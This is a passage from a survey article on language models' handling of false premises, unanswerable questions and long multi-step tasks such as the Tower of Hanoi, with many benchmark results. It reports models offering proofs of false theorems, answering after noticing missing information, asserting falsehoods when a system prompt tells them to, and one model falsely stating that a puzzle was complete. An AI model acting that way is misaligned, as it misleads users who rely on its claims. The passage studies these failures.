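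*Question the Premise* describes models as gullible and attributes this mostly to their architecture, but it also credits o4-mini's success to seven minutes of reasoning. If more reasoning was enough, the architecture didn't prevent the right answer. A failure on this test is also hard to interpret, because a model that named a false checkmate may have believed the user or misjudged the position. To be sure that there is no mate in one, a model has to check every legal move, and models often leave some out when they list them.

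In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 500 impossible chess positions, with faults such as two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first rank. They told the models to check each position first and to give no score if it was illegal. The test therefore measures whether a model can spot an impossible position when told to look for one, not whether it would object unprompted.

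Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0 per cent of the positions, GPT-5.1 90.0 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2 per cent, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0 per cent, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6 per cent and DeepSeek Chat 44.2 per cent. Only Gemini reasoned before answering. That may have helped, but GPT-5.1 came close without it, and the models differ in many other ways. Failed requests lowered Kimi's score, and it rejected 80.6 per cent of the positions it answered.

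High rejection rates are less impressive if a model also rejects legal positions. In another part of the study, the six models were asked to score 500 legal positions without pawns, and then the same positions rotated 180 degrees. They declined to score 12 per cent of the originals and 46 per cent of the rotated positions, compared with 73 per cent of the illegal positions. When they refused to score a rotated position, they nearly always called it illegal, usually claiming that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. The models had evidently misread boards that looked unusual in text, so some of their correct rejections may also have come from misreading.

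### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a statement that contradicts a proved theorem is certainly false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini change them into plausible false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined them, leaving 504 problems. In one, the original task was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered task is to prove that all its roots are real.

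The researchers sorted the responses into four groups:

- ideal, which disprove the statement and recover the original theorem
- corrected, which recover the original theorem but don't disprove the altered one
- detected, which identify the statement as false but don't recover the original
- sycophantic, which offer a proof of the false statement

GPT-5 had the lowest share of sycophantic responses among ten models, at 29.0 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1. All the models ran with their largest reasoning budget, so a lack of thinking time is unlikely to explain these responses.

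Difficulty explains some of the failures, because a model that doesn't understand a problem is unlikely to notice that someone has changed it. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 per cent of the false statements when it had failed to prove the original. It still "proved" 21.5 per cent when it had proved the original, and for GPT-OSS-120B, being able to prove the original made almost no difference.

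Telling the models to check the problem before solving it made the error less common. DeepSeek V3.1's error rate fell by 34.1 percentage points, to about 36 per cent. Most of the improvement came from responses in which the model solved the intended problem without pointing out the mistake, so a user who doesn't notice the switch ends up with a proof of a different statement.

Whether a correction of this kind counts as a success depends on the test. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) treats an input as a set of premises and a question, and calls the input flawed if the premises contain at least one fault. A response passes if any part of it identifies one of those faults and explains it clearly. A response can therefore pass even if it goes on to answer the question anyway, but it fails if it corrects the fault without mentioning it.

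*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports newer models' results on BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements based on the abstracts of mathematics research papers from February to April 2026. The researchers altered each statement so that it contradicted the paper, then asked models to prove it. A response passed if it called the statement false or said that the model could not provide a proof. The table compares these results, in per cent, with scores on sound research questions and on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

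| Model | False statements not "proved" | Research questions answered | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 67.0 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.2 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.0 | 47.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of the research questions, but GPT-5.4 resisted more than twice as many false statements. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4 on false statements, but only 7 points higher on research questions and 3 points higher on the olympiad. Better mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain the larger gain. OpenAI may have changed how it trains its models to respond to doubtful requests.

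BrokenArXiv includes no true statements, so it can't detect a model that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 doesn't reject every statement it is given, since it also proved nearly all the olympiad problems. *Euston* (2026) describes a fairer test, with equal numbers of matched true and false statements.

*Soohak*, a benchmark by Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), includes 99 problems that were flawed by accident. Mathematicians and students had submitted them as new problems, and the organisers rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The organisers then turned them into a separate test, in which a model had to diagnose the flaw to pass. GLM-5, an open-weight model, had the highest average score over three attempts, 49.5 per cent. GPT-5 scored 43.1 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 26.6 per cent.

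These scores had little to do with skill at hard problems. On the sound problems in the benchmark's most difficult set, GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 30.4 per cent. GLM-5 also often found a flaw in one attempt and missed it in another. It diagnosed 73.7 per cent of the flaws in at least one of three attempts, far more than its average.

### Missing information and nonsense questions

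A question can also be unanswerable because it leaves something out. If Ana buys some pens at £2 each, nobody can say what Ana paid. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines 20 sets of questions to test whether models decline to answer in such cases. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons why its questions may have no answer:

- a necessary fact is missing
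- nobody knows the answer yet
- the question contains a false premise
- the answer is a matter of opinion
- the user's intention is unclear
- the answer has changed since the model's training

Of the 8,220 prompts in the version that this paper used, 3,678 are unanswerable. The rest are similar questions that do have answers.

Models often notice that something is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures this with two rates. The detection rate, DR, is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model's reasoning mentions the missing or ambiguous information. The abstention rate, OAR, is the share for which the final answer declines. The share of detected problems that lead to abstention is then

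A@D = OAR / DR.

If a model detected the gap in 80 questions out of 100 but declined to answer only 40, A@D would be 0.5. The formula assumes that a model declines only after detecting the gap. The researchers checked 200 responses in which a model declined, and the model had detected the gap in all of them.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with related versions trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. It attributes the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions to the reasoning training. The reasoning models identified the missing information early but kept going, and they reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Giving them more time would therefore not obviously help.

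Reasoning also had mixed effects on BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's set of 100 plausible-sounding nonsense questions from fields such as software, finance, law and medicine. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that longer reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting the nonsense, the opposite of what happened in Piper's test. One possible reason is that a model can refute a false checkmate by searching possible moves, but no calculation exposes a nonsense question, so extra reasoning may only give the model more time to construct an answer.

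Results on BullshitBench have improved quickly, though not for every company. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from all companies accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began objecting more than 70 per cent of the time. In May 2026, the benchmark's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, showed the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly objecting to 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenging another 39.

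An independent review, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, examined 8,000 responses and found that the benchmark's scoring strongly rewards a clear refusal to engage. A model that noticed the problem but tried to help with whatever the user might have meant would get less credit, so this comparison reflects how models respond as well as their ability to detect nonsense.

Even so, it is surprising that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted fewer than one in twenty of the false mathematical research statements, given that Arena credits the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models with a large lead on nonsense questions. Evidently, a model that rejects bad questions in one subject may still accept them in another. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to tell that the statements were false, or its training may have taught it to challenge odd questions about business and software but not requests for proofs.

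### Why models answer anyway

Memorised text is a good explanation for errors on the unpuzzles, where the original solution often appears in the answer. It explains much less about BrokenArXiv, whose statements came from new papers and had no familiar false proof to copy. At most, a model could have learned the general pattern that "prove that" in textbooks and papers nearly always introduces a true statement, followed by a proof.

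Training may also teach a model to favor answering a question over objecting to it. *Euston* argues that a reasoning model learns from practice problems that it is rewarded only when it produces an answer. This fits the finding that reasoning training widened the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the fact that some models noticed information was missing from questions like the car-wash one but answered anyway.

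Different training helps, as we would expect if training is the cause. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewarded models for asking for the missing fact, giving an answer that depends on it, or declining to answer. Models from several families improved on unanswerable questions and stayed competitive on sound ones. However, the training questions came from altered logic problems, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of faulty question. Petrov and colleagues got much less from fine-tuning on examples of good responses, which reduced a small Qwen model's rate of false proofs from 55.6 to 51.0 per cent.

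When a model accepts a false premise, researchers often blame sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier work that traces sycophancy to the human ratings used in training, because raters can prefer a persuasive answer to a true one. But one of their own experiments casts doubt on whether a model that accepts a false premise is always deferring to the user.

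In that experiment, the user asked a model to come up with a theorem. The researchers replaced its reply with a false statement from their test, so that the model appeared to have written it, and the user then asked for a proof. The models offered false proofs more often than when the statement came from the user, by up to 15.6 points. If deference to the user were the main cause, they should have done so less often. Some deference may remain, because the user was still asking for a proof and rejecting the statement now meant admitting an apparent mistake, but it can't be the whole explanation. It also can't explain why DeepSeek Chat gave scores to 279 of the 500 illegal chess positions when the user had told it to reject them.

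Newer versions of a model are not always more willing to object or decline. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model complies more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt (the developer's instructions) tells it to assert something it identifies as false but rates as fairly harmless. It also declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

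The most charitable explanation is that the model assumes the question contains a mistake and answers what the user probably meant. People do this routinely, and it often helps. In the General Game Playing tests, the Gemini models applied a trading rule that the written rules had left out. This lost them marks, but many human players would have done the same.

How much this explains depends on how each test marks such answers. In BrokenMath, a response that proves the intended theorem counts as corrected, so the 29.0 per cent for GPT-5 contains only attempts to prove the false statement itself, which a charitable reading can't excuse. In *Soohak*, a model that filled in a missing assumption without comment and gave a number would fail, so some of the failures may have been reasonable guesses. The unpuzzles make sense as written and have obvious answers, so there is little reason to suspect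 a mistake. The exceptions include a version of a well-known weighing puzzle in which all 12 coins are counterfeit and the question is how to find them.

### Comparisons with people

Few of these tests come with a human score. Malek and colleagues intended the easy puzzles to be obvious, and Nezhurina and colleagues call the question about Alice easy for humans, but neither description is a measured success rate. Steel.dev's *Bullshit Benchmark*, an entry in a list of AI tests, gives no human score for the nonsense questions.

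Son and colleagues tested five teams of people, with 25 members in all, ranging from olympiad contestants to researchers with doctorates. The teams attempted 79 problems and together solved 50.6 per cent of them. That result shows how hard the problems are, not how often people notice that a problem is faulty. The survey on the car-wash question remains one of the few direct comparisons between people and models, but it concerns a hidden condition rather than a false premise.

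There is indirect evidence that people miss such flaws too. Contributors submitted the ill-posed problems in *Soohak* as sound ones, each with a complete solution, and the organisers found the faults only when they reviewed them. Test designers can make the same mistake. Malek and colleagues mention that another study of reasoning models was criticised for including unsolvable puzzles, some of them river crossings.

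## Experiments that make a simple task longer

To measure how long a model can keep going without a mistake, researchers keep every step trivial and increase the number of steps. Rewording a puzzle can expose a memorised answer, but it doesn't measure this. A model that can do the short version of a task already has the knowledge it needs for the long one, so its failures on the long one must have another cause.

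### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability

P = pⁿ.

At p = 0.99, it completes 10 steps about 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps 37 per cent and 500 steps less than 1 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task, H, that a model completes with a chosen probability s:

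H = ln s / ln p.

A model that has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 0.999, that rises to about 693 steps. A short test would hardly distinguish the two models, even though the second can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Many of these experiments use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, so a model needs about 99.93 per cent accuracy per move to have an even chance of a perfect solution.

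Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would have these results:

| Discs | Moves | Perfect solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of discs, although the error rate per move never changes. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* and note that it produces a sharp fall. Yet they also treat an abrupt fall as a sign that a model relies on rules of thumb instead of carrying out an algorithm. By their formula, a model that carried out the algorithm with rare random slips would show the same fall.

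The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the model never corrects itself. It overestimates success on long tasks if accuracy drops as the text grows or if mistakes lead to more mistakes, and underestimates it if the model checks its work. It also fails if a model uses a sound method on some attempts and a bad one on others, because the errors then cluster in the attempts that use the bad method.

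### Counting, logic and travel plans

Besides altering puzzles, Malek and colleagues generated four kinds of task whose length they could adjust. In word counting, the model counts how often one or more given words appear in a paragraph. A question is scored as solved if any of five attempts is right. GPT-4o solved every question about a single word, but only 30 per cent of those with six words and longer paragraphs. The reasoning model o1 solved 95 per cent of these, but fell below 40 per cent with three or more words in texts over ten times as long.

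In logic evaluation, the model is given a formula that combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It must choose which of four sets of values makes the formula true. With 16 different statements, o1's accuracy was 1.00 when the formula had 4 nested levels, 0.73 with 8 and 0.35 with 12, which is little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing.

The work grows faster than the number of levels, just as it grows faster than the number of discs. An "and" joins two parts, each of which can contain two more, so eight extra levels can make a formula up to 256 times as long. Malek and colleagues also found that, instead of evaluating the whole formula, models looked for shortcuts to eliminate options, an approach that works only on small problems.

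In a related task, the model must pick which of four formulas is the negation of a given one. Going from 4 levels to 12 lowered o1's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 when the statements were named with single letters, and from 1.00 to 0.62 when they were named with random 20-character strings. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with single letters rose from 0.15 to 0.82. The score of 0.15 is below chance, so it may be due to a problem with the format of the model's answers.

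The proof-tree tasks are arithmetic word problems made of linked statements, such as "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". One version mixed in 60 irrelevant sentences, which made the problems longer without adding any calculation. Averaged over four settings, the share of problems solved within five attempts fell from 68 to 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and from 45 to 36 per cent for o1. The simple formula leaves out the effect of surrounding text, which evidently changes accuracy on the steps that matter.

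Travel planning is a less clean test of length. The model has to find a route through a given number of cities within a budget, so a bigger map makes the search harder as well as longer. When the task grew from visiting 5 of 10 cities to 8 of 20, o1's score fell from 1.00 to 0.75 and DeepSeek R1's from 0.90 to 0.05. Models typically tried a few routes and declared the task impossible, or made up details that satisfied the constraints.

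### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind, in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
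| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. This happened at around eight or nine discs in the Tower of Hanoi, and most models failed River Crossing with three or more pairs.

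Near the point of failure, the models also began writing fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in carrying out exact procedures.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, is the most widely cited reply. Malek and colleagues say it started as a joke but consider some of its objections legitimate. The clearest objection is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the experiment marked models wrong for not solving those cases.

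Lawsen also objected that long solutions do not fit in the space allowed. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 discs takes roughly 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. Some models stopped well before any limit. In one transcript that Lawsen quotes, the model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A checker that tests only the list of moves can't distinguish such an answer from a failed attempt. When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models solved the puzzle for 15 discs.

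In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 discs and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. Their main finding doesn't depend on those results. A solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limits. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would leave the list incomplete rather than make an illegal move.

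*BeyondBench* (2025) reports an error of this kind from the small model Qwen3-4B. The model got the first 22 moves of a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle right, then put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. More invalid moves followed, and at move 63 its output stated that all the discs had arrived. The puzzle needs 127 moves, and 63 is the number for six discs.

### Was there a collapse?

Errors accumulate, but it is less clear that anything special happened at eight or nine discs. DeepSeek R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2 per cent of the time and never solved the nine-disc one. Nine discs take about twice as many moves, so if the error rate per move stayed the same, the expected success rate would be 18.2 per cent squared, or about 3.3 per cent. A model with that success rate would fail all 25 attempts about 43 per cent of the time, so the drop to zero needs no special explanation.

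Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of accumulated error by setting R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token. R1 then failed at eight discs as well. But the model can still make mistakes without randomness, because the most likely token can be wrong. The eight-disc puzzle also has only one standard starting position, so at temperature zero the model should give nearly the same answer every time, and repeated attempts add little evidence.

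Other results fit a constant error rate less well. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1 per cent per move. At that rate, it would solve the 31-move, five-disc puzzle only 73 per cent of the time, but its score was nearly perfect. With 12 discs, it failed before move 50. The models may have worked more carefully on small puzzles than on large ones, which would also fit the drop in thinking tokens.

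In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To rule out answer length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. This weakens the objection that output limits caused the failures, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to get every batch of moves right.

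When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four discs, which need only 15 moves. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They seem to have failed to plan, rather than made mistakes in carrying out a plan.

The River Crossing results were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version has a simple solution in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats until everyone is across after 197 trips. Partners are never separated. With a boat for three, two pairs can't travel together, so the model had to search for a solution, and it had the most trouble with only four or five pairs. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models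 Apple tested had failed to solve.

The replication therefore reproduced the Tower of Hanoi failures, but only some reasoning models failed small River Crossing puzzles, and only with some boat capacities. The number of moves is also a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

### Keeping a running total

The Tower of Hanoi tests both whether a model knows the method and whether it can carry it out. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 12 and "table" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

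When they answered without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen 3 32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result. The rate on the first turn was far lower, so the models became less accurate as the task went on.

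To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more mistakes they added to the history, the further accuracy fell. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but mistakes lowered their accuracy too. Gumaan found something similar in small models, which often became more likely to make an illegal move once that move had appeared in the text.

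Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It disappeared when they turned thinking on in the Qwen 3 models, even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that did not reason. Self-conditioning can therefore be avoided without changing the architecture, but it can make a long conversation less reliable than a series of fresh requests.

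In another test, the researchers gave the model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows the accuracy per step that this would require, calculated with the basic formula.

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948 |
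| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814 |

These models could all reason before answering. Without a chain of thought, even the very large models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six steps.

If GPT-5 were as accurate at the Tower of Hanoi as it is at keeping a running total, it would solve the ten-disc puzzle about 90 per cent of the time. But a running total is easier to get right, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in groups and check the subtotals, while each Tower of Hanoi move depends on the position that the previous moves produced.

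### Gradual decline or a sudden fall

If errors simply accumulate, with the same independent chance of error at each step, accuracy falls from the first steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking on. The constant-rate formula fitted poorly. Accuracy tended to stay close to 100 per cent on short tasks and then fall on longer ones.

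Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. To add two long numbers, for example, it should attend to only a pair of digits and a carry at each step. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, small deviations build up as the text gets longer. The model still produces the right token until the total deviation crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, they derive the accuracy

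a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the lower incomplete gamma function. The number r reflects the amount of noise, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this case with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50 per cent accuracy at 100 steps.

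| Steps | Constant error rate (% correct) | Accumulating noise, q = 2 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84 | Nearly 100 |
| 50 | 71 | 94 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 25 | 16 |
| 400 | 6 | 4 |

Neither curve has a breaking point, but the second would make a model look flawless to anyone who tested it only on 25 steps.

In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models an explicit algorithm and asked for the first c moves with ten discs. They shuffled the discs' labels so that memorised solutions would not help. The results followed the curve, which they take as evidence of accumulating noise rather than a failure to reason. The fit alone doesn't prove this, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines. A version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated deviations fitted about as well.

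A change to the multiplication prompt provides more direct support. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2 and the powers of x show each digit's place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This is consistent with the models having trouble finding the right digits, but the new prompt also changed the method of calculation.

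The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, because its results fit the formula when the prompt specified a single method. Accuracy could fall suddenly if a model switched methods, guessed the answer or cut its working short.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, report that performance fell suddenly as they increased how much a model had to keep track of. They used three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms, navigating through locked doors, and running tools that depend on each other's results. At every step, they called the model three times, to choose an action based on a written record of the state, to update the record, and to check the action without changing anything.

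In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when the state had 5 elements and never when it had 20 or more. In a finer scan, the boundary between success and failure was at about 14 elements for Haiku, 16 for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

In 71 to 78 per cent of the failed runs near the boundary that Song and Cai could compare, the model's record of the state became unreliable before its first invalid action, by a median of two steps. In the object-moving task, the agreement between Haiku's record and the true state fell from 84 per cent three steps before the invalid action to 39 per cent at the action. This is good evidence that the model acted on a faulty record instead of misapplying the rules to a correct one.

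Song and Cai's object-moving experiment is weaker evidence for a special kind of collapse. They chose the task for their main tests because it was the only candidate in a pilot that met their criteria, one of which was a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring settings. Each run also had a limit of 40 steps, so larger puzzles left less room to recover from a mistake. Within a run, the record deteriorated over several steps, so errors that accumulate quickly could still explain the sharp boundary.

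*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that a language model's error rate per step rises during long tasks because attention keeps a usable record of the model's working for only around a hundred steps. But the paper estimates this from overall accuracy, without measuring individual steps. GPT-5's 2,176 additions also suggest that any such limit depends heavily on the model and the task.

Newer reasoning models make far fewer errors on some long chains. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items are equivalent from a list of links between them. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning failed badly, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning reached an error rate of about 22 per cent with 144 items. Recent reasoning models stayed below 1 per cent, although their error rate still rose as the chain got longer.

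Utsho and colleagues tested a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine harder puzzles, including sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy still often fell by more than 50 per cent once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. These were the most recent leading models in any of these experiments, so it is unknown how far the best models of late 2026 can get before they fail.

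## Experiments that add thinking time, code or a written record

Making a task longer shows when a model starts to fail, but often doesn't show why. Researchers can narrow down the cause by giving the model one thing it may have lacked, such as more thinking time, a missing fact, a program or an accurate record of the position, and checking whether the errors go away.

### Thinking time

Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, asked models for the weekday of 100 dates and for each date's place in the traditional Chinese cycle of sixty named days, which repeats without a break just as the week does. Both answers follow from the same count of days. For example, 5 December 2026 is 28,189 days after 1 October 1949, a Saturday on which a new cycle began. Dividing 28,189 by 7 leaves no remainder, so the later date is also a Saturday. Dividing it by 60 leaves a remainder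 of 49, so the later date is the fiftieth day of its cycle.

Models with at least 4 billion parameters named 34 to 84 per cent of the weekdays correctly when they had to answer immediately, but at most 4 per cent of the cycle days. Most of their wrong weekday answers were off by one day. Han and Liu take this as a sign of recall, though a calculation that missed a leap day would produce the same error.

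With thinking on, these models named 62 to 97 per cent of the weekdays correctly. On the cycle, thinking greatly improved only two of the open models. Qwen3.8-27B went from 4 to 86 per cent and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 4 to 61, while the older Qwen3-32B went from 0 to 2. The written reasoning shows that the two Qwen3.8 models did better because, nearly every time, they recalled a date whose place in the cycle they knew and counted from there. The Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did so in at most 1 per cent of cases, and counting can't give the answer without a known starting date. A reference table that included the 1949 date raised another model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 6 to 69 per cent when it had plenty of room to think. Claude Opus 5.5, at low reasoning effort, got 98 per cent right without the table.

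In chess, thinking mostly reduces illegal moves. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists several models in both settings, besides the GPT-5 pair described earlier. The table gives the share of first attempts that were legal.

| Model | Without thinking (%) | Games | With thinking (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 68 | 99.7 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.1 | 59 | 99.7 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.1 | 30 | 96.2 | 17 |
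| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.5 | 68 | 89.7 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 287 | 83.8 | 3 |

The evidence for Gemini's decline comes from three games. GPT-5.1's illegal attempts fell from about one in 26 to one in 300, and the evidence for this improvement is much stronger.

Thinking can also make a model fail puzzles it would otherwise solve. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles mislead models, tested models on 149 puzzles with and without thinking. ChatGPT improved from 29.5 to 59.7 per cent, solving 48 puzzles only with thinking and 3 only without it. Another model improved from 46.3 to 54.4 per cent, but it solved 37 puzzles only with thinking and 25 only without it. Its net gain of 12, out of 62 puzzles where the result changed, could easily be chance.

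Thinking helps with some kinds of error more than others. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to list the words that fit a set of letter constraints. Thinking removed wrong words more than it found missing ones, so it would be little help with Gasarch's digit puzzle, where ChatGPT missed solutions. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), thinking helped Qwen3 models follow instructions that required counting or keeping track of the whole response, but hurt with nine types of instruction that required an exact local form, where a single stray punctuation mark counts as failure.

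### Facts, search and code

Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, tested models on puzzles that require both factual knowledge and calendar calculations. In each puzzle, the model must find every date that meets several conditions. A simple example might be to find every Friday the 13th in the year Barack Obama was re-elected. The model has to know that the year was 2012 and then find 13 January, 13 April and 13 July. A program generated 600 puzzles with one to six solutions each, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct date and no others.

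Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3 per cent of the puzzles, the best result among 13 models. Wang and Dong then replaced the events and other indirect clues in the puzzles with the relevant dates. GPT-5's score rose to 84.7 per cent, and GPT-4.1's rose from 35.2 to 63.0 per cent. Missing or poorly recalled facts therefore caused many of the errors, although giving the dates may also have reduced the date calculations needed.

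Reasoning made less difference. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 30.5 per cent of the puzzles without reasoning and 36.7 per cent with it, but reasoning used more than ten times as many tokens. Detailed instructions to reason step by step lowered GPT-5's score from 55.3 to 47.3 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 35.2 to 25.3 per cent. Some of these drops may be ordinary variation, since GPT-5 scored 50.1 per cent with the original prompt on a fresh set of puzzles.

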